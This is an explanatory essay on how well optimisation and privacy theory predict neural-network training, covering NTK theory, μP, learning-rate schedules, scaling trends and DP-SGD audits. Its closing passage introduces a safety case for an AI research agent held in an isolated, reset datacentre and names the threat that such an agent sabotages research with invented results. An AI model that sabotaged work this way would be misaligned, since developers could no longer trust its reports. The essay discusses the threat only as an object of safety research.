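In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2020), Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the parameters and the kernel change less during training as a network gets wider, as they should if the theory describes real designs. They found that ResNets do not follow this pattern, partly because they combine skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) with batch normalisation. Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem covers residual networks, but only at widths that no experiment can reach.

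In 2023 Wenger and colleagues asked whether the infinite-width theory is useful even as an approximation. A network with a fixed kernel should be faster to optimise with suitable algorithms, give reliable estimates of its own uncertainty, and forget less when it learns tasks one after another. They looked for these three benefits in wide versions of practical architectures and concluded that the theory did not predict how those networks behaved.

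Progressive sharpening is also evidence against a fixed kernel. With squared error, a fixed kernel would keep the sharpness nearly constant, but sharpness rose in the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained, so those networks' kernels must have changed a great deal.

Some of what the theory describes also holds outside the region where it has been proven. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that real runs often move the weights further than their theorem allows. But when they plotted the loss around several points on a training run of VGG19, the gradient was still large and moving against it still lowered the loss.

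### Classification, and theorems without a fixed kernel

Most of these proofs use squared error, but classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. Bringing that loss to zero requires ever-larger outputs, which parameters that stay near their starting values cannot produce. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) formalises this by proving that, however wide the network, if training continues forever, the kernel at some point differs from its infinite-width value by at least λ₀/(2n²), where λ₀ here is the smallest eigenvalue for their networks.

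For 50,000 examples, that guaranteed difference is only λ₀ divided by five billion, so the theorem alone does not show that the change matters. The experiments are more persuasive. Yu and colleagues trained a network with 500-unit layers for 100,000 passes through the data to tell odd from even handwritten digits. The kernel values they tracked moved far from where they started.

Few people train for that long without any regularisation. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a penalty on the parameters, in which the kernel stayed almost constant even in fairly narrow layers. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence, also stopped the divergence. The 2025 theorem does not contradict Allen-Zhu and colleagues' proof that a wide classifier reaches 100 per cent training accuracy in a finite number of steps,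 because accuracy can be perfect long before the loss is zero.

The more basic complaint is that a network with a fixed kernel hardly changes its features, the internal representations from which it computes its answers. Networks are useful largely because they learn features. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning.

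Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, does not rely on a fixed kernel. The theorem covers many designs, including a standard type of Transformer, and allows the parameters to move far from their starting values. One layer must have more than N·d units, where N is the number of examples and d is the number of values in each input and output. For CIFAR-10 images, that would be about 154 million units, which is still far too many to be practical but much closer to realistic widths than 10²⁸.

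The conclusion is weaker in exchange. With squared error, gradient descent from almost any starting point reaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point. Until then, the loss falls at every step by a factor that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the current kernel matrix. Wang proves that this eigenvalue is always positive, but it may approach zero during training, so the theorem gives no fixed limit on the time needed. The learning rate must also stay below 2/L, where L is a smoothness constant for the region that contains the run. Runs at the edge of stability violate this condition, so the theorem still relies on an unrealistic assumption.

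### μP: learning rates that carry over to larger models

The theory of wide networks has also produced a rule that engineers use. The best learning rate usually changes with a model's width, and training a very large model dozens of times to find it is too expensive. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed a way of scaling networks, the maximal update parametrisation or μP, to keep the best settings the same at every width. Unlike lazy training, μP is meant to keep every layer's features changing by a noticeable amount as the width grows, without letting them grow without bound.

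The main rule for Adam follows from a short calculation. Take a hidden layer with m inputs hⱼ, each of size about 1. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate α, so one step changes the input to the next unit by

Σ ΔWⱼhⱼ, with each ΔWⱼ about ±α

If the signs of the updates match the signs of the inputs, the m terms add up to about αm. If the signs are unrelated, most of the sum cancels and about α√m remains. μP assumes that they match, or "align", which is reasonable for a single example because the gradient for each weight is an error signal multiplied by hⱼ. α must then be proportional to 1/m to keep the change constant as the width grows. A learning rate of 0.01 at a width of 256 becomes 0.000625 at a width of 4,096, whereas without alignment it would only need to fall to 0.0025. μP also has rules for setting the initial weights and treats the input and output layers separately.

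Yang, Hu and colleagues reported the main tests in 2022. They tuned a model with 13 million parameters and transferred its settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The result beat the published BERT-large, and all the tuning took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the training run. These results show that transfer across a more than 150-fold difference in size can work. They don't isolate the benefit of μP's particular formula, because the developers of the published models may have tuned them less carefully.

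### Testing the alignment assumption

In 2024 Everett and colleagues examined the formula by training tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. They used three optimisers, four ways of scaling the network and several assumptions about how closely the weights align with the data. The best learning-rate rule was often one that earlier theory had excluded by assuming too much alignment. Settings transferred from small models to large ones under all four scalings, not just μP, and the standard scaling did better than μP once each type of layer had its own learning-rate rule.

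In 2025, Kosson and colleagues measured alignment during training. They found that in realistic set-ups such as language-model training, μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay is what keeps the features changing at a similar rate in models of different widths.

Weight decay can do this by balancing the growth that training steps cause. Suppose a matrix has p weights and each step moves every weight by α in a direction unrelated to its current value. This adds α²p to the squared length of the matrix. Weight decay of strength κ shrinks every weight by a fraction ακ, which removes about 2ακ times the squared length. The two effects balance when the squared length is αp/(2κ). The length of each step is then √(2ακ) times that of the matrix, so the relative step size depends only on the product ακ.

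If μP reduces α by a factor of 16, relative steps in the wider model become four times smaller when κ stays the same, but keep their size when κ rises by the same factor. This matches the observation, which μP's own theory had not explained, that transfer works well only with "independent" weight decay, where lowering the learning rate does not weaken the decay. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP's lower learning rates act mainly as a kind of warm-up, and they were able to largely replace those lower rates with a modified warm-up schedule.

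### A strong conclusion or a cheap test

Before 2018 it was unclear why gradient descent should ever find a global minimum of a network's loss. The global convergence theorems show that non-convexity alone need not prevent it. But they do not apply to a network with a width of 4,096, so training one to zero loss does not support the explanation based on a fixed kernel, and failing to do so does not count against the theorems.

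μP makes a much more modest claim, about where the best learning rate will be, and a wrong prediction shows up quickly. An engineer can train models with widths of 256, 512 and 1,024 at several learning rates each and see whether the best one moves. The test is useful even though the assumption behind the rule fails for most of training. By the standard proposed earlier, μP is a good idealisation in one respect, since it predicts results on networks that its authors had not yet trained.

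It is less useful for predicting where it will fail. The alignment assumption did not indicate that weight decay would matter, so an engineer who changes the weight decay should repeat the small-scale test before relying on the transferred learning rate.

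## Learning-rate schedules predicted by convex theory

A learning-rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes over a training run. Engineers choose a peak value and a curve that gives the fraction of the peak to use at each step. They found the popular curves by experiment, but in 2025 researchers showed that a theorem about convex losses predicts how these curves affect the training of language models, whose losses are not convex. This is the field's clearest example of how a theorem with a false assumption can still be useful.

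### Three schedules

Classical theory shrinks the learning rate from the start, often in proportion to 1/t at step t. Schmidt says this usually works "terribly", because it slows training down while the gradient is still large compared with the noise, which is when long steps help most. After a short warm-up, developers of language models usually follow one of three curves instead, here with peak α and a run of T steps:

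- The cosine schedule follows half a cosine wave, αₜ = ½α(1 + cos(πt/T)), so it falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.
- Linear decay follows a straight line to zero, αₜ = α(1 − t/T).
- The constant-then-cooldown schedule, also known as warmup-stable-decay, stays at the peak for most of the run and then falls linearly to zero, for example over the last 20 per cent.

If the peak is 0.001 and the run lasts 100,000 steps, the learning rate at step 90,000 is about 0.00002 on the cosine schedule, 0.0001 with linear decay and 0.0005 in the cooldown.

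The first two formulas contain T, so engineers must fix the length of the run in advance. With a cooldown, they can save the model while the rate is still constant, run the cooldown to see how good the model is, then resume from the saved copy. In 2024 Hägele and colleagues found that this schedule matches cosine on language models. Its loss curve is odd, though, because the loss falls slowly during the constant phase and then drops sharply soon after the cooldown begins.

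### A bound on the final loss

Most convex theorems bound the loss at the best point of a run or at the average of all its points, but engineers keep the last point. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a bound on the last point, which Defazio and colleagues proved in 2023 for any schedule.

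Let Sₖ be the sum of the learning rates from step k to the end, and let Aₖ = (αₖ² + … + α_T²)/Sₖ, which is an average of those same rates that gives larger ones more weight. Let v be a reference point with a low loss, D the distance from the starting point to v, and G² a cap on the average squared length of the batch gradients. If every batch's loss is convex, SGD satisfies

E[f(w_T) − f(v)] ≤ D²/(2S₁) + (G²/2)A₁ + (G²/2) Σ (αₖ/Sₖ₊₁)Aₖ

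where the sum runs over all steps k except the last.

The term D²/(2S₁) reflects the distance training has to cover, and it shrinks as the learning rates add up. The term (G²/2)A₁ accounts for long steps, which overshoot and pick up noise. These two terms alone would bound the loss at an average of the points visited. The sum is added to bound the loss at the last point instead. At a constant rate α, the fractions αₖ/Sₖ₊₁ are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, counting back from the end, so the last 20,000 steps of a run contribute about 10.5α to the sum. If the rate falls linearly to zero over those steps, Aₖ is tiny where the fractions are large, and the steps contribute only about 1.3α.

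With D = G = 1 and 100,000 steps, the formula gives the following values, ignoring warm-up:

| Schedule | Best peak learning rate | Bound on the final loss above f(v) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0009 | 0.0114 |
| Constant, with cooldown over the last 20% | 0.0016 | 0.0068 |
| Cosine | 0.0031 | 0.0065 |
| Linear decay | 0.0032 | 0.0063 |

Nobody knows D or G for a real network, so the individual numbers mean little. But changing D or G multiplies every number in a column by the same factor, so the ratios within the column stay the same. Cosine and cooldown should reach similar final losses, with a peak rate for cosine about twice as high. Both ratios agree with what engineers had already found.

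The bound also has the same unusual shape as the real loss curve. For the cooldown schedule in the table, it falls from 0.0176 to 0.0143 between steps 40,000 and 80,000, then to 0.0068 in the last 20,000 steps.

### Why the loss drops in the cooldown

Gradient descent on f(x) = |x| shows why it can help to start with a large learning rate and then lower it. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the minimum, so each step is as long as the learning rate. From x = 1.05, a rate of 0.1 reaches 0.05 in ten steps and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 forever. If the rate instead falls by 0.01 at each step after the tenth, from 0.09 down to 0.01, x moves to −0.04, 0.04, −0.03, 0.03 and so on, and the oscillation shrinks until x reaches zero after nine more steps. A constant rate of 0.01 would have taken 105 steps.

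Lowering the learning rate helps little on a parabola, because the gradient shrinks near the minimum and shortens the steps by itself. Schaipp and colleagues confirmed this in the convex bound, which drops clearly as the learning rate is lowered only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero. Language models meet that condition, because their batch gradients stay noisy even at the best solution. Gradients that do not shrink are a sign of failure in the smooth non-convex theorems, but here they help explain the drop. The convex bound also does not assume smoothness.

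The shape of an upper bound can be an artifact of slack in the proof. To rule this out, Schaipp and colleagues computed worst-case convex losses for short runs and found the drop there too. They also found it when they ran gradient descent on a convex function with two parameters.

### Predictions on language models

The researchers first compared the bound with loss curves from a 210-million-parameter Llama-style model, trained with AdamW for several different lengths. The curves and the bound look strikingly alike for both cosine and cooldown schedules. This is suggestive, but the researchers already knew the curves and compared only their shapes. The resemblance disappeared when they tried a standard bound on the best point of the run, so the choice of theorem mattered.

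The following tests are stricter because the theory made a numerical prediction. According to the bound, the best peak learning rate for linear decay is about twice the best rate for a 20 per cent cooldown. Schaipp and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters for 50,000 steps at many combinations of learning rate and cooldown length. The best rates followed the predicted curve almost exactly. Linear decay reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20 per cent cooldown.

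They then used the bound to plan longer runs. The best rate for a run of T steps is proportional to 1/√T, so a rate tuned for 50,000 steps is too high for 100,000. To avoid starting again, one can keep the first 40,000 steps, before the cooldown, and continue at a lower rate. The bound gives a multiplier of 0.525 for a run twice as long and 0.375 for one four times as long. On models with 124 and 210 million parameters, lowering the rate this way reduced the final loss by around 0.01 compared with leaving it unchanged. Getting the same improvement by training for longer instead would have taken about 6,000 extra steps in the shorter run and 14,500 in the longer one, or 6 to 7 per cent more training.

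That gain is modest, and it was measured on small models against a baseline that made no adjustment. The loss also fell more slowly than the bound predicted after the cut in the learning rate. Still, an engineer could have saved computing time by relying on the theorem, which is not true of most of the convergence theorems in earlier sections.

### Linear decay and training without a schedule

For convex losses with bounded gradients, linear decay has the best possible worst-case guarantee. In 2023, Defazio and colleagues compared it with other schedules on a range of machine-learning tasks, and it did best on average. They also replaced the theory's constant gradient bound, G, with measured gradient lengths. The resulting schedules began with a warm-up, which the constant-G version lacks.

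Later evidence on language models also supports linear decay to zero. Many developers had lowered the learning rate only to a tenth of its peak. In 2025 Bergsma and colleagues reported that a model with 610 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained on 80 tokens per parameter with linear decay to zero than when trained on 200 with decay to a tenth. They attributed the result to how AdamW averages its updates and did not appeal to convexity, so it supports the recommendation more than the convex theory behind it.

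Averaging can also replace the decay. In the example with |x|, the average of −0.05 and 0.05 is zero, so a constant rate is enough if we keep the average instead of the last point. Defazio and colleagues built their schedule-free method on this idea in 2024. It takes steps at a constant rate after warm-up, keeps a running average of the points visited, and computes each gradient at a point between the latest point and that average. The method doesn't need T, though it still has other settings to tune, and its convex guarantee matches the best worst-case convergence rate. According to Schmidt, a schedule-free version of AdamW was the only method to beat the AdamW baseline in the self-tuning track of AlgoPerf, a 2024 competition for training algorithms.

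However, the work on catastrophic overtraining suggests that decaying the learning rate makes a model lose more of its abilities in fine-tuning. If so, the lowest pretraining loss may not be the right goal. A bound on the pretraining loss does not account for abilities lost in fine-tuning.

### Why a convex bound might work on a non-convex loss

Schaipp and colleagues write that they have no explanation for the match. They note other work suggesting that neural-network losses may be reasonably close to convex, but the negative convexity ratio measured on GPT-2 makes that doubtful for a whole training run.

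The predictions about cooldown may need only a weaker condition than convexity. The extra sum in the bound comes from comparing late points of the run with one another, and these points are close together. If the loss looks convex over such short distances, as some of the measurements described earlier suggest, the predictions depend mainly on the part of the assumption that is nearly true. Measuring the convexity ratio between late points only would test this conjecture.

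Convexity may also matter less than the trade-off between covering distance and limiting bouncing. Wen and colleagues explain the cooldown by describing the loss as a river valley. Long steps make the parameters bounce between the steep sides as they drift downstream, and the cooldown lets them settle on the valley floor. Such a valley can bend, so it need not be convex, but it produces the same drop in loss. A good match with the convex bound is therefore poor evidence that the loss is convex.

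The bound would lose support if the twofold ratio between the peak rates disappeared in larger models, or if the best rate stopped falling as runs got longer. It already fails in one respect, because it contains no threshold beyond which training diverges. Doubling the best learning rate raises the bound by only 25 per cent, but the same change can make training diverge in a real network.

### Guarantee or model

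One can use a theorem as a guarantee or as a simplified description that yields predictions. A guarantee requires every assumption to be true, but its conclusion is then certain and needs no testing, even for runs that nobody has tried. A simplified description can rest on false assumptions, but the user has to test its predictions and can trust them only in conditions similar to those of the tests.

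The convex bound guarantees nothing about a language model, because the loss is not convex, the optimiser is AdamW rather than SGD, and D and G are unknown. Its predictions have still done well on a few specific questions about learning rates, in models of up to 210 million parameters. An engineer training a much larger network therefore has good reason to try the learning-rate choices it suggests, preferably on a small copy first, as with μP, but could not cite the theorem as proof that the large run will succeed.

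It is a mistake to treat a prediction as having both the certainty of the proof and the relevance of the experiments. A proof doesn't make a prediction more reliable if its assumptions are false, but we can use it to explain which quantities matter, which helps us decide what to test next.

### Extrapolation without a theorem

A formula with no proof can also succeed if the standard is tested predictions. In 2025 Luo and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss curves of a few schedules and used it to predict the curves of others. They then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss and found one that resembled constant-then-cooldown but did slightly better.

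The most influential formulas of this kind are scaling laws. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes them as an empirical finding that training loss falls as a power law as model size, data and compute grow. Suppose the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Starting from a loss of 1, three successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss by 0.109, 0.097 and 0.086. If compute grows tenfold at regular intervals, the loss should therefore fall more slowly over time.

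Recent data from OpenAI look different. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn from raw data. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the token that came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The test text was code from OpenAI's codebase, held out from training.

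In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the results for models released since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. That is roughly seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The typical probability p used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

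This refutes the forecast that the old trend would continue, but it may not refute the scaling laws. Scaling laws relate loss to compute, while OpenAI's plot shows loss by date, and Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then scaled it up and applied two years of accumulated research at about the same time. If so, a scaling law could hold throughout even though the trend over time bends sharply.

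Training methods also change. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that some estimates could be wrong by close to a factor of ten. A scaling law fitted to one training recipe doesn't cover such improvements. It assumes the recipe stays fixed, which is easy to overlook because the law has no proof that would list its assumptions.

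Part of the bend could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the held-out dataset is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape, because pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which made the earlier slope unusually flat. The new slope is based on only a few models and less than a year of data, and should be trusted no more as a forecast than the old one.

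Pachocki proposes that developers use a model's loss, measured as log-perplexity, in shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan as a commitment by each company not to cross a given limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, agrees that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. If the limit were set 0.1 below the current log-perplexity, developers would have about four and a half years to prepare at the 2022 to early 2026 rate of progress, but only about eight months at the rate since then.

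## Differentially private training: a guarantee with conditions that can be enforced

Someone with access to a trained model can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data, or recover the record. Differentially private training limits this leakage. The theorem behind it can serve as a real guarantee because the training code can enforce the theorem's conditions and the conclusion is about the leakage itself. Even so, engineers broke one of those conditions for years while reporting the guarantee as if it held.

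### What ε measures

Suppose a hospital could train a model either with or without Anna's record. Training involves random choices, so each version has many possible results. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set E of possible results,

Pr[result in E, with Anna] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result in E, without Anna] + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number δ is a small allowance, often 0.00001.

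If ε = 1, then e^ε is about 2.7, so a result with a 1 per cent chance without Anna's record has at most about a 2.7 per cent chance with it. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether her record was used can become at most 73 per cent sure. At ε = 3 the limit is 95 per cent, and at ε = 8 it is 99.97 per cent. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out that e⁸ is about 3,000 and doubt that such a guarantee means much in the worst case.

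Because E can be any set of results, the limit applies to every attack on the model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### How DP-SGD works

Abadi and colleagues introduced the standard method, DP-SGD, in 2016. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately and clip it at a threshold C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
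4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters as in ordinary SGD.

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Differentially private training must clip each example's gradient separately to limit each person's influence, whereas engineers who clip to prevent instability usually clip the gradient of the whole batch.

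The privacy proof starts from that limit. Removing Anna's record changes the sum by a vector of length at most C. To detect the change, an attacker has to distinguish two bell curves with standard deviation σC whose centres are at most C apart. In the worst case, the difficulty depends only on σ. The proof then adds up the leakage over all the steps. This works even though later gradients depend on earlier results, because the limit C holds at whatever parameters the run reaches.

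The proof therefore needs neither convexity nor smoothness. Many convergence theorems assume that no gradient is longer than some fixed bound, which is false even for a parabola, but DP-SGD enforces the bound by clipping. The privacy guarantee is also the same for any learning rate, even if training diverges, because the update uses only sums that already contain noise.

### Theorems about how well the private model learns

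Differential privacy does not guarantee that a model is accurate. In results up to 2022 that Modi and colleagues cite, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε of about 1 was 60 per cent. Accuracy above 80 per cent required ε of about 8, and models trained without differential privacy exceed 99 per cent.

Noise is one cause, and clipping is another, because it can change the direction of the average gradient. Shulgin gives an example with two gradients, (4, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (2, 0.5), which points 14 degrees away from the first axis. Clipping at C = 1 shortens the first gradient to (1, 0), so the average becomes (0.5, 0.5), which points 45 degrees away.

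This bias can stop a run in the wrong place. Some engineers set C to a quantile of the current gradient lengths, such as the median, instead of choosing it by hand. Suppose half the examples have the loss ½(x + 2)² and the other half ½x², so the average loss is lowest at x = −1. At x = 0.5, the two gradients are 2.5 and 0.5. Clipping at 0.5, which is a median of these lengths, makes both of them 0.5. The same thing happens at every positive x, so a run that starts at a positive x approaches x = 0 and stops, even with smaller steps, although the true gradient there is 1. Earlier researchers had found a similar bias with fixed thresholds.

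Raising the clipping threshold clips fewer gradients, which reduces the bias but requires adding more noise, since the noise is proportional to the threshold. In Shulgin's bound for quantile clipping, if the gradient noise has bounded variance, the bias term is proportional to the fraction of gradients clipped, and the main privacy term is inversely proportional to it. Clipping 1 per cent of gradients instead of 10 per cent makes the bias term ten times smaller and the privacy term ten times larger. A lower learning rate shrinks the privacy term but slows training.

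This bound assumes that the loss is L-smooth and that the learning rate is below a limit proportional to 1/L. An engineer can meet the conditions of the algorithm's privacy theorem, but its learning theorem depends on these assumptions, which earlier sections described as doubtful.

Some learning theorems for DP-SGD avoid the bias from clipping by assuming bounded gradients. If the clipping threshold C is above the assumed bound, clipping never happens, so the proof leaves out the effect that most needs explaining. Shulgin and colleagues removed this assumption for training across several machines. They replaced clipping with a smoother rescaling, g/(a + ‖g‖) for a positive constant a, and had each machine track what the rescaling left out. Their convergence proof still assumes a smooth loss.

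### Shuffling instead of sampling

Random batches strengthen the privacy guarantee because the attacker doesn't know which steps used Anna's record. The usual calculation of ε assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. Shuffling is faster because Poisson sampling needs random access to the whole dataset and produces batches of varying size, which run inefficiently on modern hardware.

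Abadi and colleagues mentioned the difference in 2016 and wrote that they assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Others then trained with shuffling and reported the ε for Poisson sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much this matters. For one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 10⁻⁶, they found:

| Noise σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
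|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, ε is about 10.997 when training processes the data in a fixed order known to the attacker, so shuffling provides almost no extra protection.

Equal batch sizes can reveal which batch contains Anna's record. Suppose each batch has 100 records, everyone else's clipped gradient is −1, and Anna's is +1. Every batch sums to −100 except Anna's, which sums to −98. With σ = 0.5, that difference is four standard deviations of the noise. Across 10,000 batches, noise alone produces a deviation this large less than once on average, so the attacker can usually find Anna's batch.

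With independent sampling, knowing which other records are in a batch doesn't help an attacker. Even after subtracting those records' gradients, the attacker is looking for a difference of 1, which is two standard deviations, and chance produces more than 200 differences that large.

### Auditing: attacking a model to test the claim

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, so a successful attack can disprove a claimed ε. In a privacy audit, researchers train many models with and without one chosen example, then try to guess which models saw it. If they correctly identify a fraction TPR of the models that did and wrongly accuse a fraction FPR of those that did not, then

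ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited Backpropagation Clipping, a method with a claimed ε of 0.21 and 98.9 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits. They added one mislabelled digit to the data, trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without, and guessed that a model had seen the digit if its loss on it was below 2.64. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and 174 of those trained without it. If ε were 0.21, the first number should be at most about 1.2 times the second, apart from chance variation. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79.

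The error was in the code. The training loss was an average over the batch, so the code divided each example's gradient by the batch size before clipping it. It then divided by the batch size again when calculating how much noise to add. In a batch of 100 with C = 1, one example could change the average by 1, but the code added only enough noise for a change of 0.01. The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier, very similar mistakes.

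They trained far more models than they needed. Training 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 per cent confidence, and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. A failed attack, however, would not have confirmed the claim, because another example or a better attack might have succeeded. The result also depends on the method of analysis. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested code that clipped the gradient only after averaging it over the batch. The usual analysis gave a lower bound below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained, while a stronger one gave a bound above 35.

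### What audits of shuffled training found

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to shuffling. It used 101 combinations of noise level, batches per pass and number of passes from two published studies of private image and language models. In about two-thirds of them, the audited lower bound was substantially higher than the ε for Poisson sampling. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

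| Training data | Claimed ε | Lower bound from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogues) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| QNLI (questions and sentences) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

For MNLI, the factor e^ε rises from about 20 to more than 300,000.

These figures come from simulations of a simplified version of DP-SGD in which the attacker chose every gradient in the dataset, not from attacks on the published models. The auditors also tested real training on small pictures of clothing, with a claimed ε of 1. An attacker who could plant one gradient in each batch obtained a lower bound on ε of about 3.5, but an attacker who controlled only the target's gradient found no violation, because the bound was below 1.

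The claimed values are still wrong, because differential privacy has to hold against the strongest attacker. It is much less clear whether a realistic attacker could exploit the difference. Developers can make attacks harder by keeping intermediate versions of the model secret, but they cannot count on this to lower the proven ε. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) credits Annamalai with showing that, for non-convex losses in general, releasing only the final model gives no better guarantee than releasing every noisy step. Proving a better guarantee would require assumptions about the loss.

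### Repairs and newer audits

One fix is to make the code use the Poisson sampling that the theorem assumes. The PyTorch library Opacus supports it, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to run it on large datasets by spreading the work over many machines.

Balls-and-bins sampling instead changes both the code and the theorem. As with shuffling, every example appears exactly once per pass, but the computer chooses each example's batch at random, independently of the others. Batch sizes therefore vary, and the other records no longer reveal Anna's position. Chua and colleagues found that models trained this way performed about as well as models trained with shuffling at the same noise level, and that privacy was similar to or better than under Poisson sampling.

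Researchers have since studied random allocation, a more general version in which each person's data enters a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives tight upper and lower bounds on its privacy, and *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) speeds up the calculation of ε. But *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still treats shuffling as the usual practice. It proves worst-case limits on how well DP-SGD can combine privacy with usefulness, which also apply to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

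Correct sampling doesn't protect against other errors in the code. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source privacy libraries, including Opacus, and found 13 violations. Their test runs the code on one dataset and records the output of every component that adds noise. It then runs the code again on a dataset that differs in one record, replacing those components' outputs with the recorded ones. Everything the code computes from those outputs should now be identical, so any difference means that private data has bypassed the noise. The test also checks whether one record can change the input to a noise component by more than the limit declared in the code. It doesn't require a large set of trained models, and developers can run it routinely, like any other software test.

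On ordinary DP-SGD, the lower bounds on ε from the best audits come within about 30 per cent of the proven value, so the proof is not very pessimistic. Modi and colleagues propose that designers also try to lower the audited value. They added a filter that removes unusual examples during training, and the audited lower bound fell to about zero with little loss of accuracy. However, auditors usually plant unusual examples, such as mislabelled pictures, which the filter is good at removing. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either their method is more private than the theory implies or current audits miss some of the leakage. They also proved that the original ε still holds with the filter, so users keep that guarantee even if a better attack appears.

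### Why this error could be found and fixed

Engineers lost little when Adam's convergence proof failed because they had not relied on it, but people who publish a model trained on medical records do rely on ε. On the Goodhart reading, theory and practice should be closest where people rely on the theory, but the history of DP-SGD only partly supports this. The sampling assumption was public from 2016, yet for eight years nobody showed how large an error violating it could cause. Engineers could have met the condition all along, but shuffling was faster and the reported ε looked the same either way.

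Once researchers had measured the gap, though, they knew to change how the code draws its batches, and two practical alternatives appeared within a year. Engineers have no similar way to make a network's loss smooth. The privacy claim was also specific enough to refute. An audited lower bound of 12.73 contradicts a claimed ε of 3, whereas no measurement can contradict a theorem that assumes only that some finite L exists.

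The guarantee is also easy to interpret because it limits leakage directly, whereas a small gradient has no definite implication for harm. But DP-SGD usually protects single examples rather than people. If Anna wrote ten of the training documents and each has ε = 1, the guarantee for all ten together weakens to ε = 10, even ignoring δ. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the model learns about Anna from other people's documents. If fifty of those mention her illness, the model may learn about it from them, and removing her own documents would make almost no difference.

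## AI safety arguments that rely on training to converge

Arguments that an AI system will behave well usually need training to have succeeded, whereas differentially private training keeps its guarantee even if the model learns nothing. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set out one such argument for good behaviour step by step and mark its gaps. They describe it as the first sketch of its kind to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence.

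A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Developers send the agent questions that would take a person a week or two. It works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The danger is sabotage, such as a paper with invented results. Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques make the argument strong, but the sketch shows what would have to be true for it to hold.

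### Training by debate

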